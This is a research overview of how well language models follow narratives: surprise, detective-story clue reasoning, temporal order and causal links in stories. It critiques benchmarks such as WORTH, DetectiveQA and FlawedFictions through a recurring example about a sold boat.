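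Shuffling is a much better test, because it destroys the order in which the author reveals information. In one shuffled version, the reader learns from the opening segment that the donated liver survived an accident and is fit to use, which removes much of the uncertainty before the reader gets to the accident. A model whose rating barely changes after shuffling is probably reacting to words about hospitals and danger. However, none of the ten models is current, and newer ones may well do better.

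### Twists for thirty mysteries

In *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025) studied surprise by having models write endings for 30 amateur mystery stories, each cut off where the author begins to answer its central question. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two endings for each story, one of them after seeing examples, and the small model Phi-3 wrote one. Including the original endings, there were 120 in total.

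Four students with experience in literary studies rated every ending on six qualities and picked the most surprising ending for each story. The human endings received 58 of the 120 votes. GPT-4o's endings also received 58, but it had two for each story. Phi-3's received four.

Four of the qualities helped to predict the votes. On a five-point scale, each extra point had the following effect on the odds that a student would choose an ending as the most surprising:

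| Quality of the ending | Change in odds per point |
|---|---|
| It reveals an earlier event that caused the mystery | +42% |
| It makes sense of the whole story in retrospect | +33% |
| It is good news for the protagonist | −23% |
| A typical reader could have predicted it | −39% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 60%, which doesn't fit the reported odds ratio of 0.61. The first result agrees with Brewer and Lichtenstein's theory that authors create surprise by omitting an important early event. The receipt in the boat story would score highly on this quality, since it reveals the sale that emptied the mooring. However, the same students gave both the ratings and the votes, so a student impressed by an ending may have rated it generously on everything.

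A good twist is some evidence that the model understood which question the story had left open. In one story, a British agent learns that a Soviet spy who always wore a red scarf has been murdered, then spots a red scarf in a colleague's car. The original ending reveals that the colleague killed her for defecting. In GPT-4o's ending, the spy is alive and has known the agent all along, which is unexpected but leaves the murder and the scarf unexplained. A model that understood a story may still write a poor ending, so the votes in Bissell and colleagues' study cannot be converted into a comprehension score.

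Curiosity has received less attention than suspense or surprise, although it depends most directly on noticing that information is missing. Matlin and colleagues mention a 2022 study that collected readers' ratings of all three, but their own experiments cover only suspense.

### Is the solution in the text?

Detective stories seem well suited to testing whether models follow revelation, because the author withholds a definite fact and eventually reveals it. As with FairytaleQA's prediction questions, the test works only if the text given to the model stops before the reveal.

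*WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) presents a new test and describes two earlier ones, WHODUNIT and DetectiveQA. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a board game. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) simulates readers partway through a story.

| Test | Texts | Does the model see the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| WHODUNIT | Published mysteries, median length about 220 pages | Yes, because it receives the full text |
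| DetectiveQA | Detective novels averaging over 100,000 tokens | Unclear from Zou and Xu's description |
| Leelawat and Griffin's game | 11 cases averaging 2,900 words | No |
| Wagner and colleagues' simulated readers | Stories by Agatha Christie, Arthur Conan Doyle and language models | Only when the story reaches it |
| WORTH | Two new stories of 120 and 134 sentences | Apparently not, because the text never states it |

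In WHODUNIT, GPT-4o named the culprit in 84% of the stories. Its score fell by one to three points when the testers changed the characters' names. Leelawat and Griffin interpret the drop as a sign that the model had seen the original stories in training. But such a small drop also fits a simpler explanation, that the model finds the murderer's name in the final chapter, which it can do whatever the characters are called.

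DetectiveQA has 1,200 questions in Chinese and English, each with reference reasoning steps that evaluators can use to check how a model reached its answer. These steps are an advantage only if the text given to the model ends before the detective explains the case, because otherwise the model could copy both the answer and the reasoning from the explanation.

### Solving a case as the evidence arrives

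Leelawat and Griffin's test avoids both problems. It uses a commercial game whose cases are sold only on paper, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data, and the solution stays hidden. The player reads an introduction and answers two to five questions about the case. Then the player chooses a location to visit, reads the evidence found there and answers again, until no locations are left. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 to 3 and agreed with human graders almost as often as they agreed with one another.

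The overall score averages the final score and the mean score over all stages of the case. GPT-5 scored 2.10, compared with 1.43 for the average of five computer science students and 1.80 for the best of them. Its lead came mostly from answering well early. On the final answers alone, it scored 2.41 and the best student scored 2.30. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 performed at about the 98th percentile of people like these students, but with so few participants and questions, the 95% interval runs from the 86th to the 100th percentile.

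This is good evidence that a model can reason towards a fact that the text hasn't disclosed. It is weaker evidence that a model can follow information in the order an author chooses to reveal it, because the player chooses what to read next. GPT-5 was also ahead of the students straight after the introduction, before it had visited anywhere. This lead tended to be larger on questions that required generalising from past experience. A player who knows how Sherlock Holmes stories usually turn out could do well at that stage by relying on convention. The models also did worse relative to the students on longer cases, although even the longest had only about 4,000 words.

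### Fair clues and gullible readers

Critics say that a mystery plays fair if it surprises readers with a solution that the clues support. Wagner and colleagues prove that no single way of reading can fully produce both the surprise and the sense that the clues added up.

Take a story with two suspects. At first every reader gives the true culprit a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to 1 bit of uncertainty (−log₂ 0.5). Just before the revelation, a reader who has made the best possible use of the clues has reached 0.75, or 0.42 bits, so the clues were worth 0.58 bits. A gullible reader has followed the false trails and fallen to 0.25, or 2 bits, which is 1 bit worse than knowing nothing. The gap between the two readers is 1.58 bits, exactly the value of the clues plus the depth of the misdirection. The general rule, which holds on average over the stories an author might write, is:

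depth of misdirection + value of the clues ≤ gap between the readers

For someone who reads as well as the ideal reader, the gap is zero. If the clues are good enough, that person cannot be misled. Ordinary readers can be misled and later understand the clues, because they first read the story without knowing the ending and then go back over it in memory once they know.

To apply this to real stories, Wagner and colleagues count the share of paragraphs at which a reader's best guess is the true culprit. Surprise is 1 minus the gullible reader's share. Fair play is a more capable reader's share minus the gullible reader's. If the capable reader is right at seven of ten paragraphs and the gullible reader at three, surprise is 0.7 and fair play is 0.4.

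A language model served as the gullible reader. Surprise averaged 0.64 for ten of Christie's Hercule Poirot stories and 0.34 for nine of Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories. People served as the capable readers, and fair play was 0.33 for five Poirot stories and 0.07 for six Holmes stories. These scores fit Christie's reputation for misdirection and Conan Doyle's greater interest in how a crime was committed.

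These scores describe the stories, and the model's mistakes are part of the method. The scores are poor predictors of how readers feel, with the surprise score having a correlation of only 0.15 with people's ratings of their own surprise. In "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the gullible model identified the culprit more often than the human readers did. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the readers dismissed the obvious suspect because they expected a twist.

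The boat story is unfair to the reader because nothing points to the brother before Mara finds the receipt. Until then, a careful reader can doubt that the neighbour is guilty but cannot name anyone else. A test that asked only for the culprit would give that reader the same score as someone who fully believed Mara's accusation.

### The same wrong suspects

In WORTH, a model reads a complete story, picks out the sentences that matter most as evidence and names everyone involved in the killing, without being told how many there are. Zou and Xu's team planned the solution and the key clues before writing the stories, then made the clues inconspicuous. In the second story, for example, a man called Geng Baishun limps on his left leg after a fight and walks with a crutch under his left arm. If the injury were real, he would normally hold the crutch under his right arm. The narrator mentions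 the leg and the arm but doesn't point out the mismatch.

Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted this story five times each. In 31 of the 37 usable attempts, the model accused the same three wrong people. Only six attempts listed the sentence about the crutch as evidence, and all six correctly named Geng Baishun. The models also tended to choose evidence of guilt over evidence of innocence. In 25 attempts, they cited a sentence that casts suspicion on someone, but none cited the sentence next to it, which provides an alibi. That alibi was easier to dismiss, though, because it covers the person only "most of the time".

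The 31 shared errors are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the question is ambiguous. The second story continues the first and returns to its killing, but the question of who took part in homicide doesn't specify which deaths. Two of the three wrong suspects were correct answers for the first story, so a model that named them may have been answering about the earlier death. The ambiguity doesn't explain the choice of the third, Jia Changgeng, who was not a correct answer in either story and whom the author had deliberately made to look guilty.

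Even that mistake is hard to interpret without human results. The author meant readers to suspect Jia Changgeng, so a model that suspects him halfway through has responded as intended. It has failed only if it still accuses him after reading evidence that would have changed a careful reader's mind. Thousands of people have played both stories online, but Zou and Xu have not yet prepared the players' answers for comparison, so nobody can say whether people fall for the same decoy less often than models do.

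## Can models recover the order in which events happened?

Models can recover the order of most events in a short story, though they do worse when the narrator tells the later event first. In an October 2026 test of five low-cost models, the best one got 91% of simple before-or-after pairs right when the events were told in order and 74% when they were told in flashbacks. These figures exclude the many answers it formatted badly. Several better-known tests of order contain no story, and there is very little evidence on flashbacks in whole novels.

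### Thirteen relations in time

Recovering the order of events looks like the easiest of the four abilities to test on its own. A question such as whether the boat was sold before the accusation has a definite answer, whereas readers can disagree about whose viewpoint a passage takes.

Researchers also have a formal language for order. In 1983 James Allen defined 13 relations between intervals of time, exactly one of which holds between any two events. Three of them appear in the boat story:

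| Relation | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | A ends before B starts | A: the brother sells the boat. B: Mara accuses the neighbour. |
| A during B | A starts after B starts and ends before B ends | A: Mara accuses the neighbour. B: the receipt lies hidden. |
| A overlaps B | A starts first, and ends after B starts but before B ends | A: the neighbour lives in the village. B: the receipt lies hidden. |

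Other relations between events include "meets", for when one event ends exactly as the next begins, and "after", the converse of "before". The relations can be combined. If the sale came before the accusation, and the accusation before the neighbour's departure, then the sale came before the departure. A tester can therefore check a model's answers for contradictions without knowing which are right.

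Even with clear definitions, the order of events can be hard to determine. For example, the narrator doesn't say whether the neighbour stopped mending his net before Mara accused him. The annotators for *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* compared only when events started, and could answer "too hard to tell". Even so, their average kappa for judgements of order and cause was 0.68, well short of perfect agreement.

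### A complete timeline for 360 passages

In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could work out every temporal relation in a passage at once. They wrote 360 English passages of 130 to 1,279 words, mostly personal narratives set in Bangladesh. Only 22 mention a year or a day of the month, so a reader usually has to work out the order of events from tense and phrases such as "two weeks after".

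The model receives a passage and a numbered list of its 8 to 78 events. It must return a table with a row and a column for each event, in which every cell gives the Allen relation between two events. The six events of the boat story would need 30 answers, because the table covers each of the 15 pairs in both directions. Sakhawat and colleagues scored one direction, a total of 101,880 pairs across all the passages, and used the other to look for contradictions.

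The models were compared with two trivial baselines. One always answers "before". The other gives the order in which the passage mentions the two events.

| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy on answered pairs | Always "before" on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.452 | 0.270 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.594 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.350 | 0.215 | 0.481 | 0.728 | 0.620 |
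| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.328 | 0.128 | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.202 | 0.119 | 0.345 | 0.585 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.633 |
| Always "before" | 0.607 | 0.058 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Text order | 0.601 | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.601 | 0.607 |

No model matched the accuracy of always answering "before", which is the right answer for 60.7% of the pairs. This baseline has a precision of 0.607 and a recall of 1 on "before", which gives an F1 of about 0.755. It never gives the other 12 answers, so its F1 for each is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.755 / 13, or 0.058. Four of the five models easily beat it on macro-F1.

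The experiment used mostly small or low-cost models and cost $8.84 in total, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Sakhawat and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the task, so the scores don't show how far the models fall short of human readers.

### Losing a row by one symbol

Much of the models' low accuracy came from formatting errors. In a passage with 40 events, each row of the matrix needs exactly 40 symbols. If a model wrote 41, the scoring program could not match the symbols to columns, so it marked every pair in the row wrong. More than three-quarters of DeepSeek's faulty rows were off by a single symbol.

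DeepSeek answered 60.0% of the pairs and got 75.3% of those right, so its accuracy over all pairs is 45.2%. On the pairs they answered, DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna clearly beat the "before" baseline. Gemini and Qwen still didn't, so formatting cannot explain all of Gemini's and Qwen's failures.

The answered pairs came disproportionately from short passages, which are easier. To allow for this, Sakhawat and colleagues also compared these four models on the 22,665 pairs that all of them answered. DeepSeek got 80.5% right, GPT-6-Luna 78.6%, Qwen 64.2% and Gemini 61.4%. Always answering "before" would have got 61.5% right.

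They also wrote a second program to recover answers from the faulty rows. Suppose a row needs six symbols, and the model writes a dash (for the event paired with itself), five "befores" and an "after", which is one symbol too many. Matching the symbols to columns from the left puts "before" in columns two to six, while matching them from the right puts "before" in columns two to five and "after" in column six. The program accepts the answers for columns two to five, where both matchings agree, and leaves column six blank. It then fills some of the remaining gaps using the model's answer for the same pair in the opposite direction.

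This raised the share of pairs that DeepSeek answered from 60% to 84%, and its accuracy to about 0.63, level with the "before" baseline. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.58. The original scores still fairly measure whether these models can produce a usable timeline in this format, but they greatly understate how much of the order the models recovered.

### The errors that remain

Formatting aside, the models had the most trouble with events that partly overlap. No model's F1 exceeded 0.07 for "overlaps" or its converse, while DeepSeek scored 0.65 for "before" and 0.56 for "after". Partial overlaps are rare in the passages, and narrators seldom say exactly when an event ends, so the low scores may reflect guesswork about durations more than a failure to follow the story.

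Some of the gold answers are also wrong. If A meets B and B meets C, then A must come before C, because all of B lies between them. The gold answers for 32 passages have A meeting C instead. Treating "meets" as "before" raised the models' scores slightly and didn't change their ranking.

Checking for contradictions was a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek's answers contradicted each other on only 0.3% of the pairs it answered in both directions, yet it was wrong about a quarter of the pairs it answered. A model that always followed the order of the text, for example, would give consistent answers but get every flashback wrong. Sakhawat and colleagues also used a program to turn each model's answers into the closest consistent timeline. This raised DeepSeek's accuracy to 0.591, but simply filling its blank cells with "before" raised it to 0.702.

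They conclude that the models mainly have difficulty reading relations from the text, not combining them. By combining two of its own correct answers, a model could have avoided at most 4.4% of its errors on pairs two or more sentences apart. However, these errors include blank cells, which make up nearly three-quarters of DeepSeek's errors overall. Discarding a row also removes the answers the model would have needed to combine, so the low figure is partly another effect of formatting.

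### Events told in reverse

For 24% of the pairs whose gold answer is "before" or "after", the passage mentions the later event first. All four models that gave a reasonable number of answers did worse on these pairs. With blanks counted as wrong, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.42, GPT-6-Luna's from 0.44 to 0.28, Gemini's from 0.45 to 0.21 and Qwen's from 0.26 to 0.18.

But the models also saw a list of events, which matched the order of the text for 93% of all pairs. In the boat story, a list in text order would put the accusation above the sale. A model that wrongly answered that the accusation came first might have misread the flashback or just followed the list.

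Some pairs separate these explanations because the list and the text put their events in different orders. When DeepSeek answered, its accuracy was 0.91 if both the list and the text were chronological and about 0.92 if only one was. It fell to 0.74 when both put the later event first. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar pattern, falling to 0.71. Gemini's accuracy dropped below 0.4 whenever the list put the later event first, regardless of the order in the text, so its apparent trouble with flashbacks came largely from the order of the list.

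Sakhawat and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the effect of reversed narration while holding other factors constant, including whether the gold answer was "before" or "after". They found no significant effect for any model, but this regression cannot detect any harm caused by the order of the list. Each scored question asks how an event relates to one further down the list, so the gold answer is "after" exactly when the list puts the later event first. Holding the gold answer constant therefore also holds the list order constant.

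With the gold answer left out, the combination of a reversed list and reversed narration had a significant effect on three of the four models. This version has the opposite weakness, because a model that tended to avoid answering "after" would also do badly on reversed pairs. The unscored half of the matrix helps a little, because it covers the same pairs in the opposite order, so the right answer for a reversed pair becomes "before". DeepSeek's answers in the two halves were almost always consistent, so avoidance of "after" is an unlikely explanation for its results, unless the model filled in one half from the other.

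### Order without a story

Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate order by removing the story. In *Test of Time*, they gave models lists of invented facts with start and end dates, using codes such as E69 instead of names so that the models could not rely on memory. In their example, a list of Chelsea football managers, Google's Gemini Advanced correctly named the manager before Mauricio Pochettino but got the same question wrong when codes replaced the names. Sorting entries by date was the hardest task, and the three models tested, now long out of date, got only 24% to 36% of those questions right.

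TRAM, a collection of ten datasets, relies more on general knowledge. Sample questions in *Enhancing Temporal Understanding in LLMs for Semi-structured Tables* (2024) include whether morning yoga or a farmer's working day typically starts earlier. In another, the model has to sort historical events such as the death of the emperor Claudius and a Russian offensive. A model may fail the second question only because it doesn't know the dates. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) avoids this problem by first asking the model for the year of each event and keeping only those it dates correctly. The model then sorts between 2 and 100 of them.

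None of these questions requires a reader to notice that a narrator has gone back in time. *Test of Time* gives the dates in the text, and the historical questions require the model to recall them. Mara's story gives no year, so the reader has to work out when the boat was sold from "had sold" and "the day before", then connect this with a scene from several sentences earlier. TRACIE, which *TRAVELER* (2025) describes as a test of the order of stated and implied events in short narratives, comes closer to testing this.

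Training experiments also cast doubt on whether *Test of Time* and TRAM measure a shared ability. Both tests have separate parts for calculating with dates and for understanding relations such as before and after. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on parts of each test. Scores rose by 7 to 23 percentage points on new questions from the part used for training, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on the matching part of the other test.

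Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate what each question requires, and found that training on questions about time mainly improved performance on questions that depend on knowledge. They conclude that models can do well on such tests largely by knowing how time typically works. This finding relies on a language model's ratings, and it may not apply to models larger than the ones they trained, which had at most 12 billion parameters. But this kind of knowledge could also help with stories, as common sense about boats helps with the empty mooring.

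### Remembering where a passage came

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) showed people and models pairs of 50-word extracts from Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and asked which came earlier in the book. This tested memory for the order of passages, not the order of events in the story. The people had finished the book within the past month, and the models, two versions of Llama 3.1, had the full text in their prompt. People and models both did better when the extracts were further apart, and the models got at least 70% right for the most distant pairs.

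The models did about as well after the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot. Their answers therefore relied on memory of where passages appeared in the text. That gives the order of narration, which differs from the order of events when there is a flashback. In the boat story, for example, the extract about the receipt comes last but reports the earliest event.

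### Flashbacks in novels and films

The longest passage Sakhawat and colleagues used has fewer than 1,300 words, so their results do not show whether models can follow a flashback across chapters. Recent work on long fiction has mostly built the order of events into tools and datasets. *Narrative World Model*, a memory system for novelists, keeps separate records of when events happen and when the text reveals them. In *Chronological Passage Assembling in RAG framework for Temporal Question Answering*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) improved answers on NarrativeQA by keeping retrieved passages in temporal order. This is evidence that order helps models answer questions, but the system supplied the order for them.

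*KnowMe-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from first-person narratives, handles flashbacks during data preparation by moving the remembered event to its place in time and leaving the moment of remembering where it was. A test of order could ask a model to do the same. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) tests models directly, with 497 questions on nine narrative works, but only 31 of the questions are about narrative and plot structure.

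Films provide a rough parallel. In *NEST*, Asgarov, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) asked models how pairs of events in full-length films were related, and scored pairs involving flashbacks separately. Five of the seven models scored an F1 of 0 on these pairs, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, scored 0.29. Asgarov and colleagues conclude that models assume stories present events in chronological order.

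The zeros are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Three of the five failing models also scored below 0.05 on temporal relations in general, so their scores had little room to fall. The benchmark also groups "before", "after" and "overlap" under the single label "temporal", so a model can earn credit without identifying which event came first. A language model produced most of the gold answers, and people fully annotated only five films.

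## Can models recover what caused what in a story?

Models can usually tell what caused what in a short text when the text mentions causes before their effects and the causes fit common knowledge. In 2024, leading models did much worse on texts that put the effect first or described an unusual cause. Little direct evidence shows whether newer models still make these mistakes. Tests that ask models to spot plot holes or incoherent stories mostly measure whether a model notices contradictions. Scores also depend on how the test defines a cause, because people agree closely about causes under some definitions and hardly at all under others.

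### The counterfactual test

Early psychological models treated a story as a causal chain, in which each event has at most one cause and one consequence. In 1985, the psychologists Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek described a causal network instead, in which an event can have several of each. Cevasco and van den Broek (2019), in *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension*, give three conditions for event A to be a cause of event B:

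- A does not come after B.
- A is still in force when B happens, as a goal is while someone is pursuing it.
- Without A, B would not have happened.

The last condition is a counterfactual test. *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing* (van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues, 2000) applies it "in the circumstances of the story". A storm could also carry a boat off its mooring, but there is no storm in the boat story, so the boat would still have been there without the sale.

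An event that passes this test is necessary for the other event but may not be sufficient, which here means likely to bring it about. In an example from van den Broek and colleagues, Jimmy walks through a doorway and slams the door behind him. He had to walk through first, but doing so didn't make the slam likely, because he could then have done many other things.

Applied to the boat story, the test gives six links.

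| Cause | Effect | Without the cause | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brother sells the boat | Mara finds the mooring empty | The boat would have been there | Physical |
| The brother sells the boat | He hides the receipt | He would have had no receipt to hide | Enabling |
| Mara finds the mooring empty | She accuses the neighbour | She would have had nothing to accuse him of | Psychological |
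| The brother hides the receipt | She accuses the neighbour | She might have seen it and known better | Enabling |
| She accuses the neighbour | He leaves the village | He would probably have stayed | Psychological |
| The brother hides the receipt | Mara finds it in his coat | It would not have been in the lining | Enabling |

The theory has a fourth kind of link, motivation, which connects a goal with an attempt to reach it. The table has no such link because the narrator never explains why the brother wanted to sell.

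In the studies that Cevasco and van den Broek review, readers rated events with more causal links as more important, included them in summaries more often, and recalled them more often and more quickly. O'Brien and Myers timed how long readers took to retrieve a concept from a passage. Measures based on causal links predicted these times, but the concept's position in the passage did not.

Causal links may not explain all of this. *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory* reports that people also recalled events better when they were closer in meaning to the other events in the story. An event with many causal links often involves the same people and objects as the events it is linked to, so the two effects are hard to separate.

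The number of links is also a poor guide to how much an event matters for revelation. The accusation and the hiding of the receipt have three links each, but Mara's discovery of the receipt has one. So the theory predicts that readers will rate the discovery as one of the least important events, even though the discovery changes how they see all the others.

### A chain of causes told backwards

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested models on texts whose causal structure they had fixed in advance. They had a language model invent events, then linked some of these at random into a chain, such as an art exhibition that leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The model then wrote a sentence for each link, making clear that the effect would not have happened without the cause.

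The forward versions present the events in the order of the chain, and the reverse versions start with the fundraiser and work back to the exhibition. The researchers generated about 2,500 texts. Members of the team who had not seen the chains reconstructed them correctly from 98 of 100 sample texts, so the texts were clear enough.

For each text, the researchers took ten pairs of events and asked whether one had caused the other, directly or indirectly. They compared five methods:

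- *Standard:* the model answers the question directly.
- *Step by step:* the model writes out its reasoning first.
- *Examples:* the model first sees solved examples, including one told backwards.
- *Graph:* the model puts all the events in causal order, and the researchers read the answer off that list.
- *Graph plus story:* the model gets its own list back together with the story, then answers the question.

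With the first three methods, GPT-4o did very well on the forward texts but was less accurate on the reverse texts, where its accuracy fell further as the chains got longer. It often assumed that the event mentioned first was the cause. A model that does this might conclude that Mara's brother sold the boat because of the quarrel, since the narrator mentions the sale last. The graph method worked equally well on both kinds of text, but the improvement disappeared when the model was given the story again.

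The other shortcut was to answer from common knowledge. In one text, a stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, which improves her thinking. Asked whether the job led to her happiness, a model that relied on common knowledge would answer no, although in the text it did. These texts all narrated events in forward order, so the order of narration cannot explain the errors.

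Yamin and colleagues repeated this test with causal claims from CauseNet, a database compiled from Wikipedia and other web pages. A model wrote some of the texts, and the researchers assembled others from the original web sentences. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Text | Fits the model's knowledge | Standard | Step by step | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Yes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
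| Written by a model | No | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences | Yes | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences | No | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Some of the errors on the web sentences may be due to flaws in the texts. One text is meant to show that bankruptcy leads to bad credit, then to rejection, then to anger. But its first sentence is about a workplace bully who is angry about being rejected, and the rest is about rejected loan applications. A reader who said that bankruptcy did not cause the bully's anger would be right, but the answer would be marked wrong.

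### Why the graph helped

Yamin and colleagues suggest that building the whole graph makes a model work through the entire text, and that the model falls back on its shortcuts when it sees the story again. This is plausible, but the graph method had another advantage. For the CauseNet texts, the prompt listed all the events and told the model to arrange them in a single chain. Any two events in a chain are causally linked, so the model only had to decide which came first. It could not deny that there was a link, which is the mistake that common knowledge encourages.

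The results for more complicated structures fit this explanation. Extracting the graph brought no significant improvement on CauseNet texts in which an event had several effects or several causes. In the boat story, the sale has two effects and the accusation has two causes.

It is also unclear whether returning the story undid the gain. In the graph method, the researchers looked up each answer in the model's list, but when they returned the story, they also had the model answer the question. To tell which change mattered, they would have needed to test the model with its list but without the story. Still, the prompt with the story explained that each event on the list caused all the later ones, so the model could have answered from the list alone, but it often did not.

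### What newer models do

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. The closest recent evidence is about when events happened rather than what caused them. When events were told in reverse in Sakhawat and colleagues' October 2026 test, about three-quarters of the wrong answers from DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini followed the order of narration, as did 47% of Qwen's. Some low-cost models may therefore still rely on the order of narration, although the order of the event list in the prompt may also have misled them.

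*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) tested whether models can tell cause from effect outside stories. When the researchers swapped cause and effect, models still called about half of the pairs causal. Some of these answers may be defensible, because poverty and illness, for example, can each cause the other.

*Narrative Knowledge Weaver* gives models a record of a story's events and causal links to consult. In one example, this helped a model identify a tense exchange over a meal as the reason a character puts down a ring. Models still sometimes picked the wrong trigger when several related events were plausible. These are selected cases, not an overall score. None of this work repeats the 2024 experiment on current models.

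### Plot holes

A model that understands what caused what should notice when an event in a story could not have happened. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested this with continuity errors, which they define as statements that the rest of the story implies are false.

The researchers used language models to create the errors. A model picked a fact from the first act of a story, such as a detail about a character, and rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each edited story for the main test set, and about 70% of the stories passed.

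The main set, FlawedFictions, has 207 flawed and 207 unaltered stories, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words. Models had to decide whether each story contained an error and, if so, mark both the error and the passage it contradicts. In the location score, a model gets credit for a flawed story only if it also marks at least one correct sentence for the error and at least one for the contradicted passage.

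| | Short: error or not | Short: with location | Long: error or not | Long: with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o (step by step) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Claude matched the humans, nine English students who each judged some of a sample of 50 short stories. But in about 18% of the flawed short stories, Claude correctly reported an error but put it in the wrong place. This estimate comes from the gap between its two scores, which equals 9% of all the short stories and comes entirely from the flawed half. On the long stories, even o1 barely beat a program that never reports an error. All of these models are old, so we can't infer much about current ones from their scores.

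FlawedFictions tests causal structure only in part. If the boat story called the boat red and later green, a model could notice the contradiction without knowing what caused anything. If Mara instead took the boat out fishing on Wednesday, the model would have to know that the sale had left her without it to notice the contradiction. Ahuja and colleagues mention that critics distinguish plot holes that break a plot's causal logic from harmless ones, but chose to treat both alike. They also left out facts so important that reversing them would make the story nonsensical, which probably removed some of the most important causes.

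The reported mistakes often involve motives. Models sometimes mistook a character's bluff or pretended kindness for an error in the story. To avoid this, a model has to work out why the character is acting that way, which is closer to causal understanding than comparing two statements is.

Their study of summaries gives a clearer example of a causal gap. In one fairy tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he then chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so it didn't explain how the sleeping dragon could chase the prince.

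### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 pairs of short stories. The stories in each pair differ in one passage near the beginning, then share a target sentence and an ending. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger, which makes no sense in the version that describes her as a vegetarian. Eighteen pairs came from an earlier study of human readers, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude.

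Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7. Llama 3.1 70B separated the versions best, with average ratings of 6.47 for the coherent stories and 4.61 for the incoherent ones. Qwen2.5 7B rated them nearly the same, at 6.63 and 6.61.

The models' internal activity distinguished the two versions much better. De Langis and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each model's internal activations. Just after the target sentence, it was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the end of the story, its accuracy had fallen to 60% to 82%. However, the researchers concede that the classifier may have detected surprise rather than incoherence. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is both surprising and inconsistent, while a good twist surprises readers without being inconsistent.

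They also conclude that the models detected conflicts with a setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, more readily than conflicts with a character's traits. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The target sentence's perplexity rose by more points in the stories about settings, but it also started higher there, and the proportional increases were nearly the same. On the original 18 pairs, perplexity rose by an average factor of about 1.9 for settings and 1.8 for traits. The classifier's generally higher accuracy on settings is better evidence for a difference.

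The comparison with people is weaker still. Human readers spent about the same time on the target sentences in both kinds of story, 1.97 seconds for settings and 1.91 for traits. To show that people notice both kinds of conflict equally well, the researchers would have needed to compare how much each kind slowed readers down, but they had too little data to test this.

None of these stories comes with a question about what caused what. A model could recognise that vegetarians don't eat cheeseburgers without being able to explain why Mary ordered one. If the story added that she had given up vegetarianism the week before, her order would make sense, and asking why she ordered it would test causal understanding more directly.

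Other work on consistency also rates causal structure together with other features. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) tests models on filling in missing sentences and uses a single rating for "narrative consistency" to cover causal structure, timeline, characters and tone. Two human raters agreed less on this rating than on any of the other four qualities, with a kappa of 0.49. A low rating could therefore reflect a causal error, a change of tone or a difference of opinion.

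### Physical causes and motives

A gold answer is easier to defend for a physical cause, such as why the mooring was empty, than for a motive, such as why the neighbour left. But the narrator leaves out steps even in the physical cause, such as somebody taking the boat away after the sale. In a pilot study with five annotators and twelve stories, *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) found that people gave similar causal explanations but divided them into different links. Scoring a model's network link by link would therefore penalise the model for including the buyer's trip to the harbour, even if its account was right.

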